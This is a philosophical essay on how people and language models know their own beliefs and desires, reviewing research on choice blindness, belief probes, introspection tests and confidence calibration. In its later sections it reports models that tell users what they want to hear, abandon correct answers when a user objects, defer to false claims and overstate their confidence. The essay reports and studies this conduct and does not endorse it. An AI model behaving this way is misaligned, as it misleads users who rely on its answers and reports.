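The best-known evidence against introspection comes from Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's work in the 1970s. In one study, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and said which was best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. They didn't mention position when asked for their reasons, and they denied its influence when the researchers suggested it. In another, people rated a supposed job applicant and didn't realise how much reading that the applicant had spilled coffee in the interview affected their ratings of the applicant's flexibility. Outside observers who guessed at the influences gave much the same explanations as the participants did.

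These studies cast doubt on people's knowledge of what causes their attitudes. The shoppers didn't know why they preferred a pair of stockings, but nothing suggests that they were wrong about which pair they preferred. Nisbett and Wilson themselves wrote that people can know their attitudes and current sensations with "near certainty". Someone who learned of a preference through an inner monitor that copied it, or by considering only the stockings, would not learn what caused it. The studies do challenge accounts like Lawlor's, on which people learn their attitudes by explaining something, because the shoppers were bad at explaining.

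Carruthers needs cases in which people are wrong about the attitude itself, and the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga found some in patients after surgery that cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. When he showed the word "walk" to the right half of one patient's brain, the patient stood up to leave. Asked where he was going, he answered, using the left half, that he was going to get a Coke. He seems to have invented an intention to fit what he was doing, without realizing it. In *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive as knowledge of the thoughts of others* (2011), Carruthers argues that such findings force his opponents to accept two methods of self-knowledge, one for the cases where people confabulate and one for the rest. Nichols and Stich do accept two. The patient's mistake shows that an interpretation can feel like direct knowledge, but not that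 healthy people always interpret, since surgery may have cut off the patient's monitor from the instruction that made him stand up.

### Choosing one face and defending another

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found a way to produce such mistakes in ordinary people. In their 2005 experiment, 120 participants chose the more attractive face in each of 15 pairs of photographs. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. The teaching text *Thinking and Intelligence*, from the University of Central Florida, reports that more than 75 per cent of the time, people gave reasons for the choice they hadn't made and didn't indicate that anything was wrong. Some mentioned features, such as earrings, that only the face in front of them had. The researchers call this choice blindness.

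One explanation is that people forgot which of two similar strangers they had picked. *Pitfalls to Problem Solving*, a teaching text from Lumen Learning, reports that the researchers varied how alike the faces were and whether participants had two seconds, five seconds or as long as they liked. Unlimited time improved detection, but the similarity of the faces made no significant difference.

Other researchers have found choice blindness outside the original task. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2018), in *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, studied eyewitnesses who had picked someone from a line-up and were then shown a different person as their choice. Warned witnesses were no more likely to notice the swap, although those who did notice were quicker. However, people report more swaps when the experimenter seems incompetent, which suggests that some of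 them notice but trust the experimenter over themselves. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) tested this by measuring participants' pupils as well as recording what they said, and presents evidence that people detect some swaps without reporting them. If so, the usual figures overstate choice blindness, and part of the effect is politeness or self-doubt.

The photograph swaps that people really do miss are hard to explain if an inner monitor detects their preferences. If the monitor had registered "I prefer this face" a few seconds earlier, the wrong photograph should have caused some surprise. A defender can reply that the participants made a quick choice without forming a lasting preference, so there was soon nothing left for the monitor to copy. Outward-looking accounts explain the result more easily. To say what she likes about a face, a participant looks at the photograph in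 her hand, finds something to like, and says that she likes it. She may be right about her present attitude even though she is wrong to think that her earlier choice expressed it.

Johansson and colleagues (2013) found that people can come to prefer a face they mistakenly think they chose. When participants saw the same pairs again, they were more likely to choose a face they had originally rejected if a swap had led them to think they had chosen it, and they later rated those faces as more attractive. Earlier studies of how choices affect preferences had a statistical flaw, because a person's choice partly reveals a preference that her first ratings missed. Swapping the photographs avoids this flaw, since the experimenter decides which face she will think she chose. Interpreting one's own attitudes may therefore change them, much as Gertler feared that Lucy would change her belief about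 Schroeder by thinking it over.

### One mechanism or several

If people had a monitor for their desires, it would need almost no change to cover their beliefs too, and Byrne's rule BEL would seem unnecessary. But a monitor alone wouldn't explain why the woman behind the curtains looks outside when a friend asks whether she believes it is raining. People do answer such questions by considering the world, even if they can also monitor their beliefs.

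Several philosophers see no reason to expect introspection to use a single method. Hill thinks the process varies with the state, and Jesse Prinz thinks it also varies with how a person attends to the same state. In *Introspection, What?*, Eric Schwitzgebel lists several routes to a self-ascription, including inferring it directly from a judgment about the world and simply expressing a state, as when a child says "I don't wanna" without first finding out what he wants. Macdonald hopes for a single account of how people know their thoughts and sensations, but allows that some self-knowledge has another source.

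A mixed account is acceptable in principle, since people can know the same thing in different ways, as when they tell the time from a clock, the fading light or a school bell. But a defender can blame every mistake on whichever method she isn't defending. Carruthers presses this point against those who accept two methods, because they must explain when people use each one and why people can't tell which they are using. A mixed account that predicted this in advance could be tested. It might predict that people would rarely confabulate when asked about a fresh judgment but often would when asked about a long-standing desire.

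It would also have to say what happens when the methods disagree. Suppose the woman judges that a trip to Lisbon would be wonderful, feels no pull towards it, and notices that she has passed up three cheap flights. Considering the trip suggests that she wants to go, but interpreting her behaviour suggests that she doesn't. Nichols and Stich treat it as an open empirical question which answer a person will give when her monitor and her theory of mind conflict.

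## What an artificial system would need in order to know its own beliefs and desires

Philosophers disagree about how the woman who wants to see Lisbon knows her beliefs and desires, but not about whether she has them. It isn't settled whether a language model has any. A chatbot that writes "I believe the shop is shut" reports a belief only if it has one, and even then the belief may have played no part in producing the sentence.

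### How training might give a state its function

Dretske's theory of representation requires a state with the function of indicating something, but it doesn't require a brain. In *Explaining Behavior*, he held that learning can give a state this function. Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, illustrates the idea with a rat in a box where pressing a bar delivers food only while a light is on. Some state inside the rat occurs only when the light is on, so it indicates the light, but at first it has no connection with the bar. Because the state indicates the light, training makes it cause bar-pressing. From then on, the state has the function of indicating the light and, on Dretske's account, is at least a primitive belief.

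Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, explains that learning is what Dretske calls a structuring cause. When a room cools, the drop in temperature triggers a thermostat to turn on the heater. The structuring cause is what someone did earlier to connect the thermostat to the heater and not to the washing machine. Learning plays this role in the rat. In a language model, a user's question triggers a pattern of internal activity, and training explains why that pattern leads to one answer rather than another.

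Training usually begins with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next word of a text. An automatic procedure then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual word more probable. Developers often follow this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and further adjustments make the kind they rate highly more likely. The engineers choose these procedures, but not what each internal state will do. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) compares this process to natural selection and holds that an arrangement of parameters gets its function from its role in reducing errors during training. If so, a model's states can misrepresent. As *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, a state whose function is to represent one thing is in error when something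 else activates it.

People's role in training the model doesn't mean that they gave it its functions, as they gave the thermostat its function. *Robot Intentionality III*, from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, reproduces a passage in which Dretske says that a recipe for thought can't include anyone's interpretations, just as a recipe for candy can't include candy. The rat's state meets this condition even though an experimenter decides when the rat gets food, because the state owes its function to what it indicates and what it comes to cause, and nobody has to interpret it. The people who rate a chatbot's answers don't interpret its internal states either, since they never see them.

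It is harder to say what a state has the function of indicating. Stich points out that the switch for the rat's light also connects the bar to the food supply. The rat's state therefore indicates the light, the position of the switch and the availability of food, and Stich sees no way to decide which of these it represents. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, also argues that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails, though he thinks the failure points towards a better theory.

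This problem affects nearly everything a language model might believe. A state that occurs when the model processes "Paris is in France" could have the function of indicating where Paris is, or what people write about it. Pretraining rewards the model for predicting text, and a popular falsehood can be as useful for that as a truth. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) finds it hard to identify a function in pretraining that concerns the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), consider whether human feedback could supply one, since raters may favour answers that are true. That would help, though raters can reward only what they take to be true. Training on tasks with an independent check, such as whether a program runs, would connect the model's states more closely to facts.

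One of Ludwig's objections is that the rat's state comes to cause one kind of movement, while a belief can lead to almost any behaviour. A man who believes that you have insulted him may hit you, plan revenge or do nothing, depending on what else he believes and wants. Ludwig doubts that reinforcement could fit a state for such a flexible role. Language models may be better examples for Dretske than rats, because training adjusts a very large number of parameters together, over many kinds of text. Training can therefore preserve a state that is useful only in combination with many others.

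### When an internal state would count as a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reject the argument that a model has no beliefs because it only predicts words. Evolution selected humans for reproducing, and they came to track the truth because it helped them reproduce. A model might likewise track the truth because this helps it predict words. One can test a person's beliefs by offering her bets, but a model can't collect its winnings and may not care about money, so Herrmann and Levinstein recommend looking inside the model to find out whether it tracks the truth.

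Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for a belief-like state, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** the state should mostly be correct on subjects where we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence:** it should respect logic and survive rewording, so that a model that represents "Paris is in France" as true represents "Paris is not in France" as false.
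- **Uniformity:** the model should represent truth in the same way whether the subject is cities or numbers.
- **Use:** the model should rely on the state in working out what to write.

Researchers look for such states with a probe, a separate program that reads a model's internal activity and classifies the sentence it is processing as true or false. One set of probes classified statements of common facts correctly more than 80 per cent of the time. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probes had apparently detected something that merely correlated with truth in the original sentences. To test whether a model uses a state that seems to mark a sentence as true, researchers can alter that state and see whether the model's answers get worse, as Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark did. They also found signs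 that models represent truth differently in positive and negative statements about cities, which is weak evidence against uniformity.

A model could fail the uniformity test and still have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein include this requirement largely because it makes beliefs easier to find, and they accept that a model might track truth in a more piecemeal way. Passing the other tests wouldn't prove that a model has beliefs either, because researchers can check accuracy only on well-established facts, which most people also believe. A state that marked sentences as "believed by most Westerners" could therefore pass for one that marked them as true. Such a state could be fairly coherent, and a model that predicts what people write would certainly use it. This is the same problem Stich raised about the rat. The best test would be a task in which the model can succeed only by acting on evidence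 that popular opinion is wrong.

A probe measures the state a model is in while it processes a sentence, and that state is more like a judgment than a stored belief. The nearest thing to a stored belief would be a lasting tendency, fixed by the model's parameters, to enter that state whenever the subject comes up.

### Language agents and what they want

Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, finds it natural to speak loosely of a chatbot's beliefs, but notes that nobody can ask a simple chatbot to go and see whether a particular pot is full of water. The case for attributing beliefs is stronger for systems that can look and act. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, make that case for language agents, programs that give a language model a memory and use the model to make and carry out plans.

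Their main example is a simulated town called Smallville, built by Joon Sung Park and colleagues in 2023. Each resident has a file of sentences recording what it has observed and what it wants, and a language model uses these to plan its day. One resident's initial description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited everybody in town, asked what activities they would like, and used their suggestions.

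Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that this agent has beliefs and desires on most philosophical theories. If a desire is a disposition to bring something about, given what one believes, the agent wanted a party because it was disposed to bring one about. If an agent has beliefs and desires when they best explain its behavior, this agent has them because its conversations make little sense unless it wanted a party. If a belief is an inner representation with the right effects, the sentences in the file qualify because they have a meaning and influence what the agent does. The exceptions include theories on which wanting something requires a disposition to feel pleasure, and theories that define belief by details of human psychology that a language agent may not share.

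The most serious objection is that a novelist could give her characters beliefs and desires and work out, step by step, what each would do, without any character thereby wanting anything. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answer that such a character is like a marionette, because any explanation of what it does involves someone else's thoughts about what it does. They hold that a system has a mind of its own only if its behaviour doesn't depend on another's mind in this way. But the language model in Smallville also works out what a resident with a given file would do. If the model has thoughts about the resident, the resident looks like a marionette too. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini can reply that the model is part of the agent, and they compare it to the agent's cerebral cortex. That reply is reasonable when one model serves one agent, but less convincing when the same model produces the whole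 town's plans.

What a desire would be depends on the system. In Smallville, it is a sentence in a file that begins "You desire that ...", together with the program that uses the sentence in planning. If a language model has no such file, its desires would have to be in its parameters. Herrmann and Levinstein find it unclear whether language models have preferences, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that the models' desires are stable enough.

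Dretske's account of desire doesn't fit these models well. According to Ludwig, he identified a basic desire for something with that thing's tendency to strengthen the links that lead to it. The rat wants food because getting food makes it more likely to press the bar next time. High ratings have this effect on a language model during training, but developers normally keep the parameters fixed once people are using the model, so on this account it would then want nothing. This test seems wrong, because a rat that could no longer learn but still ran to its food would surely want it. A better candidate for a desire is a lasting disposition to steer towards some outcome, across conversations and differently worded requests, by whatever means the model represents as effective.

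An agent could have some desires recorded in a file and others that came from training, and these could conflict. The file might record a desire to please every guest, while training disposes the underlying model to refuse some of their requests. If the agent consulted the file to find out what it wanted, it would miss the desires that came from training.

### Reports that depend on the state

The Smallville agent could report its recorded desires using a mechanism much like Nichols and Stich's copying mechanism, which really would be trivial to build in this case. It would only have to find the right line in the agent's file and change "You desire" to "I want". The report would then be grounded, meaning that the state it describes causes the report and that the report would change if the state did.

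Many of the things chatbots write about themselves probably aren't grounded in their inner states. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, holds that a machine's statement is evidence of its inner states only if it is about that machine and depends on the state it describes. To find out where such statements come from, Šekrst followed two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo 2, through 66 stages of pretraining and searched their training texts. The stock denial of being conscious was almost absent from the pretraining text but common in the much smaller set of example conversations that developers used afterwards. Šekrst concludes that a trained denial is no better evidence than a trained claim to be conscious. These models were far smaller than the ones most people use, but the reasoning applies to any self-description that a model would give regardless of its state.

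In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) propose a "lightweight" definition: a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism that helped to cause it. They follow François Kammerer and Keith Frankish, who count a process as introspection if a system uses it to represent its own current mental states in a way that can guide its behaviour. Neither definition requires the system to be conscious or to observe its internal states directly.

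Comșa and Shanahan tested their definition on Google's Gemini models. They asked one to write a poem about elephants and describe how it had done so. It listed six steps, including reading the poem aloud several times, which it could not do. They concluded that it was imitating human writers. They then asked a model to write a sentence about elephants and judge from it whether its temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, was high or low. The model can't read this setting directly. At a low temperature, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, called this simple and factual, and answered "low". At a high temperature, it wrote about hordes stampeding for love and answered "high". It wasn't always right, but when it was, the setting had affected the sentence and the sentence had led to the answer. Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal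 case of introspection.

### Doing better than an outsider

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that this definition is too broad. Suppose someone takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. If he reads it and says he has a fever, his report is accurate and his temperature helped cause it. But he hasn't introspected, because anyone else in the room could have read the thermometer.

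One proposal is that a system introspects only if it learns about its internal states through a process more reliable than any a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. A model would meet this condition if it could report a state that outsiders could find only with a computationally intensive probe. Estimating its sampling temperature by reading a sentence it wrote wouldn't count, because anyone can read the sentence.

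They also repeated the temperature test on four GPT and Gemini models, asking for factual, ordinary or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns and murlocs (creatures from a computer game). The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the actual temperature. In a second experiment, models judged the temperature used to generate sentences, some their own and some from other models. They did no better than chance, and no better on their own sentences than on another model's. The original result therefore seems to depend more on the style of the sentence than on the temperature. The experiments don't refute the lightweight definition, because a report that didn't follow the temperature wouldn't satisfy it either. The thermometer example is a better argument against that definition.

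Some models may meet the stricter standard. *Looking Inward* (Binder et al., 2025) found that models could predict their own behaviour better than a second model could, though only on simple tasks. But a model could predict what it will write without knowing what it believes.

Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *Introspective Machines*, are more optimistic, arguing that language models may be able to introspect and may even do so better than people. They reject five objections: that the training text offers no direct route to self-knowledge, that a model's fixed knowledge can't keep up with its changing states, that reinforcement learning distorts its reports, that models themselves deny having an inner life, and that they merely mimic language. Their boldest suggestion is that models are so good at finding patterns that they could develop a better theory of mind than humans have. *Skepticism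 about Introspection in LLMs*, a forum essay, defends the first objection, arguing that there may be no way to work out the results of introspection from statistical patterns in what people have written.

A better theory of mind would make a model's judgments about itself more reliable, but a second model with the same theory and evidence could judge the first equally well. Cappelen and Dever's suggestion would therefore give models the kind of self-knowledge Ryle thought people have, which involves no special access to one's own mind. This counts as introspection if Gopnik is right about humans, but not by Song and colleagues' standard.

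### Whose state it is

Zakharova argues in *Missing the Subject* that introspection needs a subject who lasts through it, so reliable reports wouldn't be enough. Successive steps of one conversation with a chatbot may run on different machines in different data centres. A written record connects these steps, and the system rereads it each time. Zakharova doesn't think such a record can substitute for the memories, beliefs and desires that connect the stages of a person's life.

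Requiring a subject to persist over time seems too demanding for a momentary judgment. A man with severe amnesia can say that he is thirsty, even if he will forget it within a minute. Zakharova recognises that someone might think a subject that exists only for a moment can introspect. Persistence matters more for a desire like a woman's ten-year wish to see Lisbon, since whoever has that wish must exist for all ten years. A language model's parameters persist between conversations, so any standing desire would have to belong to the model and not to the conversation.

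Zakharova's second argument, which doesn't depend on persistence, is that the temperature reports lack what philosophers call immunity to error through misidentification. A person who feels hungry may be wrong about whether it is hunger, but she can't sensibly wonder, "Someone is hungry, but is it me?" The model's reports can go wrong in this way, because the model relies on text that another system could have written. Song's group makes much the same objection, that the evidence is available to everyone.

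Zakharova also argues that, on the lightweight account, mere self-regulation counts as introspection. A network of thermostats can monitor its own states, adjust them and send reports to the owner's phone. Kammerer and Frankish could reply that thermostats have no mental states to introspect. Zakharova answers that the monitoring process could be the same in a system that does have mental states. That may be true, but it isn't clear why introspection should need a special process as well as a special subject matter.

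### A system that only follows BEL

Suppose a system has belief-like states and answers every question about its beliefs by following Byrne's rule BEL. When a user asks whether it believes the corner shop is shut, it works out whether the shop is shut and, if so, says that it believes so.

This system passes Comșa and Shanahan's test, because its belief about the shop causes its report, and it would have answered differently if it had represented the shop as open. Kammerer and Frankish also require the system to represent its belief in a way that can guide what it does. A system that put "I believe that" in front of its answers by rote might not meet this requirement. It would be more likely to meet it if it used its representation of the belief, for example to warn the user that it could be mistaken about the shop.

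If Zakharova is right about persistence, no current language model meets her standard, whatever method it uses. But a BEL-follower does seem to have the immunity to misidentification she asks for, even though a fact about a shop isn't information about anyone. The system that draws the conclusion from its own belief is the one that has the belief, so it can't have mistaken someone else for itself. The exception is role-play, because when a chatbot plays a character who thinks the shop is shut, "I" may refer to the character.

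The system fails the standard of Song and colleagues because a user who wants to know whether it believes that the shop is shut can ask, "Is the shop shut?" He learns as much from the answer as he would from a self-report, and the answer takes slightly less computation to produce. Suzy's mother used the same method when she asked whether the dog was loose.

The standard is too strict as a definition of self-knowledge. A friend can learn what the woman believes by asking her whether the shop is shut, but she doesn't then stop knowing it herself. The standard also makes introspection depend on what other people can do. If someone invented a cheap and accurate brain scanner, she would no longer count as introspecting, even though nothing in her had changed. Her friend also has to wait for her answer, while she can use BEL, which doesn't work on other people. So she can know what she believes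 in a way he can't, even if his way is just as reliable.

Song and colleagues want to know when we could learn something from a model's self-reports that we couldn't find out as easily without them. They don't claim to capture every intuition about introspection. For their purpose, their verdict on BEL is right, because the user learns nothing about the system from "I believe that the shop is shut" that he wouldn't have learned from "The shop is shut."

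BEL may also be less safe for a language model than for a person. Byrne's defence relies on the fact that nobody can reason from a premise without believing it. But a model can continue from a sentence in a conversation because a user asserted it, because it belongs to a story, or because people rated agreeable answers highly. Herrmann and Levinstein say that fine-tuning makes models better at telling users what they want to hear. If the model represents the shop as open but, to please the user, writes that it is shut, and then applies BEL to what it has written, it will ascribe to itself a belief it doesn't have. It will also mislead a user who asks only about the shop.

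To do better than an outsider here, the model would have to report that it represents the shop as open even though it has just said the shop is closed. It couldn't learn this from its own answer, so its report would have to depend on the internal state in some other way. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, includes this kind of dependence among his four criteria for introspection in language models.

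## Language models' reports about their beliefs

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether it believes that Nissan makes the Infiniti QX line of cars. If the chatbot follows BEL, it draws on whatever training has stored about those cars, as it would if asked only who makes them, and then writes "I believe that Nissan makes them."

The self-ascription is true if the state behind it also guides what the model does elsewhere, for example when it lists Nissan's products or advises someone who needs a spare part. There is then good reason to call the state a belief, and both of the model's answers come from it.

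Training can break this link by teaching the model set ways of talking about itself. A model may give a stock denial that it has beliefs, like the denials of consciousness that Šekrst studied, and still answer the question about the car correctly.

Role-play and deference to the user are harder to detect because they affect both answers. A model that goes along with a user's claim that Fiat makes the car, or plays a salesman who thinks so, will also say it believes that Fiat makes the car.

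Models also predict poorly how often they will defer to users. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how often models abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, and asked the models to predict these rates for different academic subjects. Given only a description of the test, the models nearly always denied that they would give in. Their predictions improved when they saw the exact questions, but matched the measured rates slightly better when the models were asked about capable AI agents in general (a correlation of 0.43) than about themselves (0.37).

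A speaker who follows BEL will never sincerely say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." G. E. Moore pointed out that this sentence could be true but is absurd to assert. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, asked 12 models whether such sentences made sense when someone called Robin said them. The models accepted them less often than ordinary sentences and more often than contradictions, as people do. When Robin was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, acceptance rose by 40 percentage points on average, or 53 if the models could reason in writing first. So the models distinguish asserting something from merely voicing it, which is also the difference between a sincere answer and a line in a role-play.

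They don't seem to do this by working out what Robin believes. Many models answered that Robin might have uttered the sentence in situations where their own ratings implied she wouldn't have. Their written reasoning often applied a known rule about the paradox, and in some model families it named Moore nearly every time. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned a fact about sentences rather than a requirement on speakers. A model could still follow BEL in its own case, since Gordon's child can reliably say "I think it's raining" without a theory of assertion.

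### Stored knowledge against contrary text

To find out whether a model's reports match its beliefs, researchers must measure the beliefs without relying on the reports. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to do this for questions on which a model's stored knowledge conflicts with the text in its prompt. In one prompt, the researchers cited Encyclopedia Britannica as saying that Fiat manufactured the Infiniti QX, then asked who manufactured it. The model reasoned in writing before giving its final answer.

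A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which produces a new internal state for every word or part of a word. The researchers copied these states, one at a time, into a second run of the same model. Each copy replaced one word in the sentence "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and the second run then continued the text. If the continuation mentioned Nissan, the researchers counted the copied state as containing Nissan. They called the result belief dominance, which is roughly

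> dominance of an answer = states from which the answer can be decoded ÷ states examined.

The score is the dominance of the true answer minus that of the false one, so it is positive when stored knowledge prevails. The median score for Google's Gemma 3 27B was 0.45 when nothing contradicted its knowledge and −0.35 when the prompt asserted a false answer. The median for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B fell less, from 0.61 to 0.21, and stayed positive. On prompts containing a false claim, Gemma scored −0.01 when the researchers told it to trust its own knowledge and −0.49 when they told it to treat the user as authoritative.

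This last result complicates the worry about deference, because a model that says what the user wants to hear may not be concealing a settled contrary belief. The instruction to defer can change the model's internal states as well as its words. "I believe that Fiat makes it" might be a fair report of the model's state in that conversation, though a poor guide to what it would say in the next one.

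Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also checked that these states affect the answer. When they strengthened the answer a model had rejected, its final preference moved towards that answer on 67 to 85 per cent of the factual questions, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. This partly meets Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement that a model use its beliefs. But the measure detects content better than attitude, because a model that keeps returning to Fiat to reject it also has Fiat in its internal states. Averaging over the whole passage of reasoning reduces this problem but does not remove it.

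The researchers then tested whether the models could report their own dominance scores. They sorted the scores into low, middle and high, and showed each model 30 questions with their labels, ten from each class. The model then had to label new questions without being told what the labels meant. Guessing would give the right label a third of the time. Gemma labelled 42 to 48 per cent of factual questions correctly, and Llama 46 to 54 per cent. On a harder task about which noun a pronoun refers to, Gemma still beat chance, but Llama did so only barely.

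The models might have been responding to the wording of the questions. To test this, the researchers inserted a state representing the false answer and left the text unchanged. Gemma then labelled the false answer's dominance "high" on 47 per cent of factual questions, up from 17 per cent. The researchers took this as preliminary evidence that models monitor their beliefs.

### Predicting the labels from two names

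Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, asked whether someone with no access to the model's internal states could predict the same labels. They trained simple classifiers on half of the 900 factual examples in their three classes, tested them on the other half, and repeated this with 15 random splits. Each classifier received only two names, each represented by the fixed list of numbers that the model assigns to a word before it processes any context. For example, if the question was about the capital of France and the text gave it as Rome, one classifier received "France" and "Rome" and another received "Paris" and "Rome". Neither received the rest of the prompt, so they had no sign that it contained a falsehood.

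| Share of labels predicted correctly | Llama, true answer | Llama, false answer | Gemma, true answer | Gemma, false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model, from 30 examples | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Classifier with the subject and the false answer | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Classifier with the true and false answers | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

In every column, the classifiers did at least as well as the models. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers relied on simple properties such as how common a name is, since models recall facts about common names better and may be less likely to change their answers about them when contradicted.

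The re-test shows that the models could have succeeded without any access to their internal states, so their success doesn't establish that they had such access. It doesn't show that the models used the names, because the classifiers learned from up to 450 examples and the models from only 30. The effect of the inserted state doesn't establish access either. If a model was estimating the labels from the names, adding a strong representation of one name would disturb that estimate too.

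None of this counts against the transparency method. Singh and colleagues criticize the claim that models have a dedicated capacity to inspect their hidden states. They mention Byrne's approach as a different view of introspection and say that such views are easier to satisfy. A stranger who knows how famous Paris is could guess that someone believes it is the capital of France, but that person can still use BEL to find out that she believes it. The stranger's guess would matter only under the third-party standard of Song, Lederman and colleagues.

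The labelling task didn't test the transparency method either. A model can use BEL to work out that it believes Paris is the capital of France, but not how far Paris outweighs Rome across twenty layers of its network, because no fact about France settles that. A better test would compare a model's answers to "Is p true?" and "Do you believe p?" with an independent measure of the state behind them, both in ordinary conversations and in ones where a user presses for the wrong answer.

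### Judging sentences and producing them

Grammar offers an independent measure of this kind. A language model assigns a probability to any string of words, and a model that has learned English grammar should give "The cats sleep" a higher probability than "The cats sleeps". Researchers can also ask the model which sentence is better. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, used both methods on 21 open models, with about a thousand pairs of sentences and eight phrasings of the question.

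The models did well by either method, but the two methods often disagreed about particular pairs. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers then tested whether a model's answers matched its own probabilities more closely than another model's. Any two models trained on similar text will resemble each other, so the fairest comparison is with a nearly identical model, such as one that differs only in the random numbers used to start its training. The answers matched the model's own probabilities no better than they matched those of the nearly identical model. A second experiment, about which word best continues a text, gave the same result.

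The question "Is this sentence grammatical?" is about the sentence, so a model can answer it well without knowing anything about itself. The weak agreement between the methods creates the problem for belief reports. If one state governs what a model writes and another governs its answers to questions about writing, BEL will reveal only the second. The model would be like Gertler's Nick, who sincerely denies that spilled salt is unlucky but reaches for a pinch anyway. One could object that a string's probability isn't a belief about grammar, since it also depends on how common the words are. Comparing sentences that differ in a single feature reduces this effect, but a preference for producing one sentence over another may still be too simple to be a belief.

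Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, found a similar split in a setting where a belief has an exact correct value. They gave nine open models evidence about a possibly biased coin. Someone who starts with no idea of the bias and sees k heads in n tosses should give the next toss a probability of heads of

> (k + 1) / (n + 2).

One head in two coin tosses gives an estimate of 0.5 for the chance of heads, and so do 20 heads in 40. Another head should raise the first estimate to 0.6 but the second only to about 0.51, because the second is based on more evidence. Two thinkers can therefore state the same estimate even though one holds it more firmly than the other.

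What the smaller models said about the coin depended on the form of the evidence. When Llama 3.1 8B saw a list of 64 tosses, the outcomes it then generated followed the proportion of heads in the list, but the smaller models' stated estimates barely did in some cases. When a source told the models the coin's rate, their stated estimates followed it closely, but Llama's generated outcomes were almost unaffected by it. Some larger models' stated estimates matched the list well.

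The firmness of the models' beliefs was unreliable at every model size. Li and colleagues calculated how many observations each belief was worth by comparing how much new tosses moved the models' predictions. A belief based on 64 tosses should be worth 64 observations, but it was worth 20 to 53 when the model saw the tosses listed and 9 to 151 when it saw only the totals. When a model first wrote out the counts as part of its reasoning, the belief was worth 58 to 67. The researchers think the models hold an answer without the evidence behind it and reconstruct the answer's weight from whatever text they can reread. A correct report of what a model believes may therefore reveal little about how easily the belief will change.

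### How sure models say they are

Researchers usually check a model's stated confidence against its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80 per cent confidence, about 80 per cent of them are right. Some 2026 models come fairly close to this on ordinary test questions. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 7 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, which got 76 per cent of the questions right. The gap was 34 points for the much cheaper Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which got 55 per cent right.

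Language models' estimates of what they can solve have larger errors on harder problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, and state a probability for each. On the 87 problems that remained after an audit, its average stated probability was 62 per cent, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved 9. Some of this gap comes from how it chose the problems, since including only those it rated at 50 per cent or higher favours problems it overrated. The ranking was still informative, as the model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75 per cent chance and 5 of the other 70.

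Poor calibration does not imply poor self-knowledge. A mathematician who says she is certain of a proof may be reporting her confidence accurately even if the proof is wrong. To learn whether a model's stated confidence reflects its actual confidence, we need to know what else affects the number it gives.

A model's stated confidence depends partly on its habits of speech. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) quizzed several models on reading charts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 both answered 97.1 per cent of the questions correctly, but their stated confidence averaged 98 and 89 per cent respectively. Gemini 3.1 Pro also averaged 98 per cent confidence but answered only 84 per cent correctly. The same stated confidence evidently corresponds to different levels of accuracy in different models, so a user would need a model's past record to interpret it.

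A model's stated confidence in an answer also depends on who appears to have given it. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open models a question with a proposed answer, and placed the same answer either in the model's own turn of the conversation or in the user's. On average, the models' stated confidence was 18 points higher when the answer appeared to be their own, and the difference was more than 25 points when they chose from phrases such as "somewhat high". The researchers also found that the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant is the main cause of poor calibration.

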